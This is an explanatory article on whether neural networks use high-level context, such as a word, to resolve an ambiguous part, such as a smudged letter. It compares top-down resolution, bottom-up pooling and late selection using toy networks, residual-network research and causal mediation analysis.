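# Whether trained neural networks use high-level context to resolve low-level ambiguity

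## What it means to resolve a local ambiguity with high-level context

A local ambiguity is a part of an input that, taken alone, fits two or more interpretations. The usual example is a smudged capital letter with two uprights that lean towards each other without quite meeting and a bar across the middle. Readers take it for an H when it sits between a T and an E, reading THE, and for an A when it sits between a C and a T, reading CAT. The ink is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the context. Context here means everything in the input, or in a prompt that accompanies it, other than the ambiguous part.

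Such cases are common in ordinary handwriting. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, Mirman and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a handwritten shape that reads as "went" in one sentence and "event" in another. It also includes a picture of a Dalmatian made up of blotches that mean nothing individually. The Dalmatian is the extreme case because only the whole picture is unambiguous.

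We can describe the same ink at several levels, as strokes, letters, words or a sentence. A representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial network, that carries information about one of these things. It is low-level if it encodes a part (an edge, a letter, a patch of an image) and high-level if it encodes the whole that the part belongs to (an object, a word, a scene). The labels are relative, because a letter is a whole made of strokes but also part of a word. If a trained network reads the smudge in C_T as an A, the question is whether a representation of the word CAT changed the network's representation of the smudge, or whether the network reached A some other way.

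### How the networks work

A neural network transforms its input through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. In a network that classifies objects in images, the input is a grid of brightness values and the output is a score for each category. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often just replacing negative values with zero. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a very large set of examples. They normally stay fixed after training. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as a vertical edge, fur or the letter A, that an activation or pattern of activations tracks. Features form during training rather than being written by hand,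 so researchers have to discover them afterwards, for instance by checking which inputs make a given activation rise.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect the unit. In a convolutional network, the standard design for computer vision through most of the 2010s, each unit takes its input from a small window of the layer below. With 3 by 3 windows, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a unit in the second on 5 by 5, and a unit in the third on 7 by 7. Receptive fields grow faster in the many networks that also shrink the grid between layers. In the early layers, the neighbouring letters lie outside the receptive fields of the units centred on the smudge, so they cannot affect those units, however the network is trained.

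Researchers call the features hierarchical because each stage combines the outputs of the stage before it, so later features can be larger and more complex. *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors* describes the classical picture of the visual system, which has a similar hierarchy. In this picture, cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) respond to short edges of a certain orientation, cells in the next area, V2, to angled junctions, cells in V4 to the outlines of shapes, and cells in the temporal lobe to particular classes of object.

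A transformer, the design behind current language models and many vision models, handles space differently. It cuts the input into pieces (square patches of an image, or fragments of words) and keeps a separate list of numbers, a vector, for each piece all the way through the network. Pieces exchange information through attention. For the piece at position $i$, the network computes a query vector $q_i$, compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

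$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the information available from position $j$. In a typical vision transformer, any patch can receive information from any other starting in the first layer, so the smudge can receive information about the C and the T almost immediately. In most language models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Context that comes after an ambiguous word can therefore change the final answer, but not the vector at the ambiguous word.

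In transformers, and in many convolutional networks since 2015, a block (a small group of layers) also adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. The running sum $x$ is called the residual stream. An early block may add "two leaning uprights and a bar" to the vector for the smudged patch, and that information can still be there when a later block adds something about the word. The same vector can therefore hold both low-level and high-level information, so depth in the network is only a rough guide to the level of the information found there.

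Unlike brains, the standard versions of these networks have no feedback connections, which carry activity from a later stage back to an earlier one. A language model that writes text does take each new word back in as input, but the computation for any one position runs only once, from the first layer to the last.

### Where the question comes from

The question is older than deep learning and comes from the study of human vision. Its best-known demonstration uses Mooney images, which contain only pure black and pure white. Researchers typically make one by blurring a greyscale photograph, then turning every pixel above some brightness white and every other pixel black (Reining, Matthies and colleagues, 2026, *MooneyMaker*). At first, most people see blobs, because they cannot tell which edges belong to an object and which to a shadow. After they see the original photograph, the same blobs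 look like a dog, or whatever the photograph showed.

Flounders, González-García and colleagues (2019), in *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, showed 18 people 33 Mooney images, each six times before the matching photograph and six times after. An image counted as recognised if the viewer reported recognising it in at least four of the six showings. By this measure, viewers recognised 34.0% of the images before the photograph and 87.4% after. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because it was significantly larger than the gain for six other images paired with photographs that did not match.

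Reining and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 30 observers, who typed what they saw in 54 images before and after seeing the originals. Seeing the originals improved interpretation for all five image-making techniques compared, and most for images whose edges the researchers had deliberately disrupted. Even after seeing the originals, though, people interpreted those images less well than they had interpreted the other images beforehand, so prior knowledge helped a great deal but did not make up for everything the processing removed.

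The C and the T that help a reader identify a smudged letter are on the page with it, but a viewer who recognizes a Mooney image after seeing the original photograph relies on memory. A network with fixed weights that processes one image at a time retains nothing from earlier images, so to give it the same help, an experimenter has to put the photograph, or a description of it, in the same input as the Mooney image.

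Flounders and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of brain activity and found that responses to different Mooney images became more distinct from one another after people had seen the original photographs. The change began around 500 milliseconds after the image appeared, by which time recognition of a clear image is usually over. The delay fits their suggestion that recognizing Mooney images depends on slow loops between distant brain regions, though a delay alone does not show which way the activity travelled. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, a brain-imaging study, reports that activity in V1 carried more information about which Mooney image a person was viewing once that person knew what it showed. If so, knowledge of the whole image reaches the cortical stage that processes short edges. But functional imaging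 of this kind is too slow to show whether the change in V1 came before recognition or followed from it.

The wiring for such an influence exists. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, traced connections in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and found twice as many feedback pathways as feedforward ones. The feedforward pathways were stronger on average, though, and the total number of neurons did not differ significantly between the two directions, so the ratio is often overstated when people cite it as a sign that feedback dominates vision. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, showed that the V1 neurons that project to V2 receive direct connections back from V2.

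Findings like these have led some machine-learning researchers to propose changes to artificial networks. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue for designs that combine top-down context with incoming signals at every level of the hierarchy, and they count this among the properties on which deep learning still needs much more progress. Their proposal leaves open whether ordinary trained networks already do something similar without being designed to.

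### Three ways to reach the same letter

The clearest worked example of a whole acting on a part is a small hand-built model from long before modern deep learning. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, set up one layer of units for the strokes of letters, one for letters at each of four positions, and one for words. Units that agree with each other, such as K in fourth position and the word WORK, excite each other in both directions, while rival letters in the same position inhibit each other, as do rival words. At each small time step, every unit adds up its input:

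$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j [a_j]^{+} w_{ij} + e_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, the plus sign means that only units with activation above zero send output, $w_{ij}$ is the connection strength from $j$ to $i$, and $e_i$ is external input. Positive net input pushes the unit's activation towards 1, negative net input pushes it towards a floor, and a decay term pulls it back towards its resting level.

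McClelland and colleagues describe what happens when the model receives W, O, R and a damaged last letter whose visible strokes fit K and R equally well. At first, the activations of K and R rise together. At the word level, only WORK fits all four positions, so it becomes more active than the other words and suppresses them. It also sends activation back down to K, which then suppresses R. After a few cycles, the letter level itself represents the last letter as K.

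Two small changes to this model, each made separately, give the two rival accounts. The first sets all the word-to-letter weights to zero. K and R then stay tied at the letter level because the strokes support them equally, but WORK is still the most active word, so a response read from the word level would still be K. The second removes the word units and adds direct connections from W, O and R in the first three positions to K in the fourth, with strengths that reflect how often these letters occur together in English. K is then more active than R at the letter level, even though nothing in the model represents a word.

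The three accounts, stated for networks in general, are these:

- Top-down resolution: a high-level representation causally changes the low-level representation of the ambiguous part towards one interpretation.
- Bottom-up context pooling: the network combines the evidence from the part with low-level evidence from its neighbours, with no high-level representation in between.
- Late selection: the part stays ambiguous inside the network, and the network settles on one interpretation only near the output.

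The border between pooling and top-down resolution is not perfectly sharp. A unit that responds to W, O and R together is already partly a word unit, and the units in a trained network have no labels. Where pooling ends depends on what one counts as a representation of the whole. A network can also combine strategies, for example by pooling neighbouring evidence in its early layers and leaving the remaining ambiguity to be resolved at the end.

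All three accounts can produce the same final answer, and this holds for graded answers as well as for simple cases like WORK. The right degree of belief in each reading follows from Bayes' formula. For the smudge,

$$p(A \mid \text{ink}) = \frac{p(A)\,p(\text{ink} \mid A)}{p(A)\,p(\text{ink} \mid A) + p(H)\,p(\text{ink} \mid H)}$$

where $p(A)$ and $p(H)$ are the probabilities of the two letters given their neighbours. Say the ink looks rather more like an H, with $p(\text{ink} \mid H) = 0.6$ and $p(\text{ink} \mid A) = 0.2$, but between C and T an A is much more probable, at 0.9 against 0.1. Then the probability of A is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06), or 0.75, and context has overruled the ink. Nothing in the formula fixes where in a system the multiplication happens, or whether activity has to travel backwards for it to happen.

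Psychologists argued about this point for decades. By McClelland's account, Dominic Massaro, Dennis Norris and others held that sending information in both directions would distort correct inference. In *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, McClelland (2013) responds with three procedures for finding the probabilities of letters in context. One involves no two-way interaction. The other two pass information in both directions; one computes the probabilities exactly, and the other draws samples from the correct distribution. He concedes that the 1981 model failed to fit some of the human data, but attributes this to details of that model rather than to two-way interaction. His argument is that top-down processing can give correct answers. But since a procedure without two-way interaction can give them too, correct answers are not evidence of top-down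 processing, and we can't tell how a network resolves C_T just from the fact that it always reads it as CAT. Distinguishing the accounts requires evidence about the network's internal processing, or cases where the accounts predict different errors.

### Two senses of "top-down"

Much of the disagreement about whether neural networks use high-level context to resolve local ambiguity is about what "top-down" means. *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* (Rauss and Pourtois, 2013) collects the definitions used in psychology and neuroscience and shows that they differ. Two of those definitions are relevant here.

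A process is top-down in terms of wiring if activity runs from a later stage to an earlier one. This definition is easy to check but too broad. Rauss and Pourtois note that researchers have used the term for both a wave of feedback into V1 in anaesthetised ferrets and long-range inputs that appear when mice wake up. A term that covers both can hardly mean that the animal's knowledge is guiding its perception.

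In the functional sense, a process is top-down if it takes a higher-level representation as input and produces or modifies a lower-level one. Rauss and Pourtois quote this definition from the vision scientist Stephen Palmer. It does not specify the direction of any connection. The list above uses "top-down resolution" in this sense.

Either sense can apply without the other. Rauss and Pourtois propose that feedback between neighbouring areas is a normal part of bottom-up processing. They also discuss an experiment by Peter Tse and Patrick Cavanagh, who showed people a Chinese character one stroke at a time. Most Chinese participants saw the last stroke move from left to right, as a writer would draw it, while American participants saw it move from right to left. Feedback carrying knowledge of writing could explain what the Chinese participants saw, but Tse and Cavanagh noted that years of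 reading might instead have altered the forward circuitry that groups strokes. In that case, the knowledge would take effect without any feedback at the moment of seeing.

In a trained network this second possibility is the normal case, because everything the network has learned about words is in its forward weights. Using learned knowledge therefore cannot be enough for top-down resolution, or every trained network would qualify. A filter that has learned to favour A between C and T is only pooling. Top-down resolution requires a representation of the whole that is active for this particular input and changes the representation of the part. Some authors use "top-down" more loosely for any influence of context on a local response, which includes pooling, so researchers can agree about what a network does but disagree about whether to call it top-down.

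A standard convolutional network or vision transformer has no top-down processing in its wiring, because its early layers finish before its later layers begin. It could still have top-down processing in function. The vector for the smudged patch continues through the residual stream, so a middle layer that has identified the word could change what that vector encodes about the letter. The lack of feedback connections doesn't rule this out, since a feedback loop that runs for a fixed number of steps is exactly equivalent to some deeper network without a loop.

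## Theoretical arguments on how a network without feedback could work top-down

### The letter example in Bayes' rule

Before comparing ways to compute the identity of the smudged letter, we need the right answer. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds, the ratio of one alternative's probability to the other's:

$$\frac{p(H \mid \text{ink, frame})}{p(A \mid \text{ink, frame})} = \frac{p(H \mid \text{frame})}{p(A \mid \text{frame})} \times \frac{p(\text{ink} \mid H)}{p(\text{ink} \mid A)}$$

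The frame is the pair of clear letters on either side of the ambiguous one. Suppose the strokes favour A over H by 3 to 1, and the frame T_E favours H by 99 to 1. The odds for H are then 99 × 1/3, or 33 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The frame C_T favours A by 99 to 1, so the odds for H fall to 1 to 297, a probability of about 0.003. With no frame, H would have a probability of 0.25.

The calculation assumes that the frame affects the ink only through the identity of the letter. This is reasonable for print but less so for joined handwriting, where one letter changes how the writer starts the next.

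Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.60 and that of 3 is about 1.10, so the log-odds for H in T_E are 4.60 − 1.10 = 3.50. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts 3.50 back into a probability of 0.97. McClelland points out that a common type of artificial unit already works this way. It adds weighted inputs and a constant, then applies the logistic function. If the constant is the logarithm of the prior odds and each weight is the logarithm of how strongly one piece of evidence favours H over A, the unit's output is exactly the Bayesian probability, so a single unit can combine context with ink.

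Human readers show the same additive pattern. McClelland reproduces John Morton's analysis of an experiment in which people read four or eight words of context and then tried to identify a word flashed for up to 120 milliseconds. For "raspberries", the eight-word context was "We all like jam made from strawberries and". Context and exposure time had additive effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. The 1981 interactive activation model failed to fit this pattern, but any system that combines independent evidence correctly will produce it.

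### Two toy networks with the same outputs

The first toy network only pools. It has one output unit, for H as opposed to A, with these inputs:

- −1.10 from the strokes of the middle letter
- +2.30 from a T in first position, or −2.30 from a C there
- +2.30 from an E in third position, or −2.30 from a T there

For T_E the total is 2.30 + 2.30 − 1.10 = 3.50, which gives 0.97. For C_T it is −5.70, which gives 0.003. The network produces these different results for the two contexts even though nothing in it represents a word.

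The second network has three layers. The first layer identifies the outer letters and assigns provisional values to the middle one, 0.25 for H and 0.75 for A. The second layer copies these values forward and also contains a unit for THE and a unit for CAT, which take their input from the outer letters alone. In T_E, the THE unit reaches 0.99 and the CAT unit 0.01. The third layer multiplies the value for each letter by the activation of the word that contains it, giving 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475 for H and 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 for A. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.97 and 0.03. In C_T, the same steps give H a value of 0.003.

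| Value in the second network | T_E | C_T |
|---|---|---|
| H, from the strokes alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| THE | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CAT | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| H, after the word units have acted | 0.97 | 0.003 |

The second network has only forward connections, but its third layer contains a new version of the letter representation, which the word representation has changed. The network therefore performs top-down resolution in the functional sense. Interactive activation models, such as the one in *Word contexts enhance the neural representation of individual letters*, do this with feedback, whereas the word units here send their activity forward to a later copy of the letter level.

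The word units have to leave out the strokes of the middle letter. If they included them, the odds of THE over CAT would be 33 to 1, and the third layer would apply the 3-to-1 stroke evidence a second time. The final odds for H would then drop to 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92. Double counting is one way that two-way exchange between levels can distort an inference, and a designer can avoid it by excluding a letter's own evidence from the message sent back to it.

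If the word units use weights of the same size as those in the first network, the two networks give the same output for every input, including mixed frames such as T_T, where both fall back to 0.25. Distinguishing them therefore requires an internal test, such as switching off the word units.

### Turning a loop into a stack of layers

The second network is small enough to write down by hand. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives a general recipe for building such networks. The review argues for recurrent models, meaning models whose connections form loops. Its recipe starts from a plain network with three stages, called areas, and adds feedback connections between areas and lateral connections, which carry an area's activity back into the same area at the next time step.

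At step 1, activity passes from area 1 through area 2 to area 3, as in any feedforward network. At step 2, area 1 updates again, now using its own earlier activity and that of the areas above it. Areas 2 and 3 follow, and the cycle repeats at step 3. To unroll this network, we draw each area at each step as a separate layer and place the nine layers in a row, so area 1 at step 2 becomes the fourth layer. The feedback connection from area 3 to area 1 now runs from the third layer to the fourth, and the one from area 2 to area 1 runs from the second to the fourth. All the connections point forward, and the outputs are identical to those of the loop. The only remaining sign of the loop is that some connections have identical weights, because they are copies of one another. Dropping that requirement gives a larger family of feedforward networks that includes the unrolled loop as a special case.

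For letters and words, the same recipe looks like this. Let $\ell_t$ be the activity of the letter level at step $t$, $w_t$ the activity of the word level, and $x$ the strokes:

$$w_t = g(\ell_t), \qquad \ell_{t+1} = f(x, w_t)$$

If the initial letter values are based on the strokes alone, one round produces the sequence $\ell_1$, $w_1$, $\ell_2$, which is the second toy network. More rounds produce the process that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe for a still image, in which a first guess about the whole refines the representation of the parts, the refined parts improve the guess, and so on until the network settles.

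This proves that a network without feedback can resolve ambiguity top-down, but it proves less about the networks people train. One limit is size. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that an unrolled loop can be far too deep to fit in a brain or run on available hardware, even when the loop itself is compact. One or two rounds may be enough for a three-letter word, but a cluttered scene in which many ambiguous parts constrain each other may need many more. A loop that keeps running on a stream of images can't be unrolled into any finite stack, because it can in principle hold on to information indefinitely.

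A more serious problem for the inference is that training doesn't have to find the unrolled loop, even when the network has room for it. Once the layers can have different weights, the fourth layer need not repeat what the first does. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an alternative, amortised inference, in which a network learns to map the image directly to the answer instead of improving a guess step by step. They compare it to buying clothes off the rack, which usually fit a little worse than tailored ones, though the pooling network in the letter example gets the exact answer in one step. They treat the two strategies as ends of a continuum, so a trained network of moderate depth could lie anywhere between them.

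### Residual networks as unrolled loops

Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, look more like unrolled loops than other feedforward networks do. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, make the link exact for one case. If every block applies the same function $K$, then

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

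and the stack is a one-layer recurrent network that receives the image at the start and then works on its own output. Part of their motivation was a mismatch in depth. Residual networks had up to 1,202 layers by then, while the main object-recognition pathway in the primate brain has about half a dozen areas, and loops within and between those areas could make up the difference.

Ordinary residual networks have different weights in every block, so the exact equivalence doesn't apply to them. Liao and Poggio therefore trained networks with and without shared weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, and found that sharing weights preserved most of the accuracy.

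Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, had more difficulty when they shared weights among the later blocks within each section of a 110-layer network. Activations grew out of control at the start of training, and the network overfitted. They remedied this by giving each repetition its own normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. Liao and Poggio had also found this necessary. The shared network then had a test error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many weights and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network, which had three times as many. Jastrzębski and colleagues note that Liao and Poggio had run an easier test, comparing shallow residual networks with shared networks that had more blocks.

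Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) worked in the other direction in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They trained a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, to reproduce the layer-by-layer activations of DINOv2, a widely used trained vision transformer. Three such blocks reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against 84.5% for the original. The imitation was worse at labelling every pixel of an image, scoring 43.0 against 47.5 on a standard measure of overlap. This matters here because labelling pixels depends more than classifying whole images on what the network encodes about each part.

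Each block in the imitation also receives a learned signal for the layer it is meant to reproduce, so the imitation isn't a pure loop. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) adds that the imitation still relies on several distinct blocks, which leaves open whether one block could replace the whole stack. Jacobs and colleagues also found that untrained transformers were easier to imitate than trained ones, so some of the resemblance to a loop must come from the residual design rather than from training.

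Even if a residual network exactly matched an unrolled recurrent network, that wouldn't make it top-down. The loop in Liao and Poggio's equivalence runs from a layer to itself, so it is lateral recurrence in van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's terms. To get feedback between levels, Liao and Poggio had to build a different model, with several states standing for areas such as V1 and V4 and connections running both ways. For a residual network to work top-down, its running state $h$ would have to represent both the word and the letter at once, and $K$ would have to use the representation of the word to change that of the letter.

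### Blocks that refine the same features

Other researchers have studied what the blocks of a trained residual network do to the features they receive. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) argues, largely from experiments by Andreas Veit and colleagues, that these networks can't be fully described as a hierarchy with new features at every layer. Removing any single layer from a plain 15-layer network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to around 90%, no better than guessing among ten categories, while removing a layer from a residual network did only minor damage. Reordering layers within a 110-layer residual network also raised the error gradually. If each layer depended on a completely new set of features from the one before, one would expect performance to collapse.

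Greff and colleagues propose that the blocks within a stage, a run of blocks with the same grid size and number of features, all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. The level of abstraction jumps only between stages, where the network changes the size of the grid. To make this precise, they write $a_i^k$ for the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ for the value it is converging on. The estimates should be right on average over images:

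$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next gives $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$. The difference $a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}$ is what the block adds, $F_i$, so $\mathbb{E}[F_i] = 0$.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition with 5,000 ImageNet validation images and a 50-layer residual network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, didn't fit the condition, because its earlier blocks appeared to underestimate the final values. In the caption of their plot, they describe the error as close to zero in all four stages, but in the text they claim this only for the first three. They suggest that the misfit marks a weak point in the network's design. It could equally mean that the last stage, where one would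 most expect to find representations of whole objects, does something other than refinement.

Passing the test is also consistent with refinement without establishing it. $A_i$ is unknown, so the error has to be measured against a substitute, most naturally the feature's value at the end of the stage. If blocks just added random numbers with an average of zero, the average error would still be zero at every block, and its spread would shrink towards the end because fewer random additions remain. The evidence from removing and reordering layers is stronger.

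A zero average also doesn't mean that blocks have no effect on ambiguous parts. Suppose a block raises the log-odds of H by 4.60 whenever the smudge is in T_E and lowers them by 4.60 whenever it is in C_T. If both frames are equally common, the average addition is zero, even though the block determines how every smudge is read. Both toy networks could make these additions.

Jastrzębski and colleagues define refinement by its effect on the network's errors. For a small addition $F_j$ to the activations $h_j$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the number that training tries to reduce) changes by approximately

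$$F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

so training favours additions that point against the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. In trained networks, they found that every block's addition did point that way on average, especially in the higher blocks. The alignment was loose, however. For the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the two directions was around −0.1, where −1 would be perfect opposition.

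Jastrzębski and colleagues also found a division of labour that Greff and colleagues play down. The first blocks changed the representation drastically in networks with few other layers to do so, and removing the first block was catastrophic. Later blocks made small adjustments, which mainly helped images close to the border between two categories. When they ran the last block of the 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, with its output scaled down, accuracy on these borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. That is a gain of about five images, since there were only 51 of them on average, and the loss on the whole test set increased.

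Borderline images are the closest thing in these experiments to an ambiguous letter. But the late blocks adjusted the evidence for a category of the whole image, just before it reached the classifier. This is closer to late selection than to revising the representation of a part.

### Refinement from a wider area

Later blocks contain high-level information and refine earlier features, but the refinement may not depend on that information. Later blocks also take in a wider area of the image, so an improved estimate could come from low-level evidence a little further away.

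Greff and colleagues give a good example from Brian Chu and colleagues' visualisations of one filter in the first stage of a 50-layer residual network. After the first block, three of the nine image patches that activated the filter most strongly showed light sources, and six showed highlights, which are bright reflections on shiny surfaces. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. A bright spot seen on its own could be either a lamp or a reflection, and the filter came to separate them by using the surroundings.

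This is contextual disambiguation in a trained feedforward network, but it is probably not top-down. In the standard 50-layer design, a unit's receptive field is 19 pixels wide after the first block of that stage, 27 after the second and 35 after the third. A 35-pixel square covers about 2.4% of the usual 224-by-224-pixel input. A unit with so small a window can't represent the scene or any large object in it. But the window does contain the shading around the spot, which may be enough to tell a reflection from a lamp.

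Repeated refinement doesn't need a high level either. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte discuss networks that trace contours using lateral connections and simple local rules about which edges tend to continue each other. The clearest pairs of edges link up first, and these links provide context for less clear ones. Eventually, evidence from far across the image may determine how the network interprets an ambiguous edge, although the rules cover only pairs of neighbouring edges. Unrolled, such a network would look like a stack of blocks that refine the same features, and it would still be pooling context bottom-up.

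In a transformer, all patches can exchange information from the start, so the receptive field doesn't help separate the accounts. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair, in which later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, as support for the iterative view. Jacobs and colleagues saw a similar effect in DINOv2. When they slightly disturbed the activations partway through the network, the activations moved back towards their original course. Both findings show that later layers can change what earlier layers produced, but not what information they use to do so. Jacobs and colleagues also found that the patch vectors increasingly moved in a common direction in the last layers. One would expect this if information about the whole image reached every patch, but also if the patches were only losing their local detail.

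Taken strictly, Greff and colleagues' account even counts against top-down resolution. If every block in a stage works at the same level of abstraction, no block has a higher-level representation to draw on. The network could use its representation of a word to revise that of a letter only if both were present in the same stage, so the stage would have to mix levels. Such mixing is easier to imagine in a transformer, which typically keeps the same patches and vector size throughout, than in a convolutional network that shrinks its grid several times.

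The training task also matters. In a network trained only to name the word, the layers after the word units don't use the letter, so changing its representation there would not affect the output. The gradient in Jastrzębski and colleagues' formula would therefore be zero in that direction, and training would not encourage the network to revise the letter. Training would encourage such revision if the network had to report the letter itself or label each part of an image. Top-down resolution should therefore be more likely in networks trained on tasks about parts than in those trained only to classify whole images.

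### Networks without skip connections

A skip connection, such as the addition in a residual block, carries activations past one or more layers unchanged. Plain convolutional networks have no skip connections, so each layer's output replaces its input. Such a network can use the word to revise its representation of the smudged letter only if the intervening layers copy information about the smudge forward until the word is represented.

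In principle, a layer can copy a feature exactly with a 3 by 3 filter that has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else, since the usual non-linear step leaves positive values unchanged. But training has to find those weights in every layer the feature passes through. As *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains, a residual block only has to push its added term to zero to pass its input on, which should be easier than making a stack of non-linear layers approximate a copy.

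Copying a feature also uses one of the layer's limited number of channels, each of which stores one value at each grid position. When the network halves the height and width of its grid, four neighbouring values have to fit into one position, so keeping all of them takes four channels. After a second halving, it takes sixteen. In a network trained to name objects, those channels are usually more useful for other features.

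The network could also discard the detail and rebuild the letter from the word. In the second toy network, this would mean relying on the word units alone, which give H a probability of 0.99 in T_E instead of 0.97. The probability would be 0.99 whatever the strokes looked like, because the rebuilt letter would depend only on what normally stands between T and E.

In an option between these two, the network could carry forward only the 3-to-1 odds and discard everything else about the ink, because the correct answer depends on the strokes only through those odds. This would work even in a plain network, as long as an early layer had already narrowed the smudge down to H or A. If the word later pointed to a letter other than H or A, the network would no longer have the stroke information needed to check it.

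## What evidence can tell top-down resolution from the alternatives

The pooling network in the letter example gives the same outputs as the revising network, whose word units change its letter values. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence about what happens between input and output.

The table lists each account's predictions for three measurements inside a network. A property is readable at a layer if a probe, a small classifier trained on that layer's activations, can recover it.

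| What to measure | Top-down resolution | Bottom-up context pooling | Late selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which whole and part become readable | The whole first, then the settled reading of the part | Either order; the part can settle before the whole is readable, or without it | The whole may be readable early; a settled reading appears only near the output |
| The part's own representation in later layers | Moves towards one reading after the whole has become readable | Moves towards one reading as low-level evidence from the neighbours arrives | Stays ambiguous |
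| Effect of giving the high-level representation its value from another context | Changes the part's representation | Leaves both the part's representation and the answer alone | Leaves the part's representation alone but can change the answer |

The order in which the smudged letter and the word are resolved is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. It can count against top-down resolution, for example if the letter is resolved in layer 4 and no good probe can read the word before layer 9. But finding that the word is resolved first is compatible with every account. T and E are enough to identify THE, so a probe could read the word from the pooling network's representations of the outer letters before any unit had combined them with the smudged one.

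The order also depends on the test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, probed BERT, a transformer language model, for seven linguistic properties. For each property they calculated an expected layer, which is an average over layers weighted by how much each layer improved the probe. When the examples spanned similar lengths of text, grammatical links between words had a lower expected layer than names of people and places. The order reversed when the grammatical examples all spanned nine or more tokens (words or word fragments) and the names three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven properties. A study of ambiguous images could have the same problem if the context that resolves the ambiguous part is further away in some images than in others.

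The ambiguous part's representation in later layers is better evidence against late selection, because under that account it should never settle on one interpretation. But top-down resolution and pooling both move the representation in the same direction, so we need to intervene on the network to tell them apart.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect compares patients with and without the drug. To find the direct effect, we would give each patient the drug but hold their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect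 effect, we would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

In the letter example, the context plays the part of the drug, the word representation that of the aspirin, and the letter representation that of the disease. Let $c$ be the actual context and $c'$ an alternative one. $H(c)$ is the high-level activation that context $c$ produces (here $H$ stands for "high-level", not for the letter). $L(c, h)$ is a readout of the ambiguous part's low-level representation when the context is $c$ and an experimenter has set the high-level activation to $h$. Then

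$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{E}[L(c, H(c'))] - \mathbb{E}[L(c, H(c))]$$

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}[L(c', H(c))] - \mathbb{E}[L(c, H(c))]$$

where IE is the indirect effect, DE the direct effect, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over test inputs. Some publications reverse the sign. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, subtract the altered run from the unaltered one.

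These quantities are hard to measure in people because, as Pearl notes, the experimenter would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment. But researchers can run a network on the same input under any intervention they like, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find a single neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They did the same with attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, using other sentences. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on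 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

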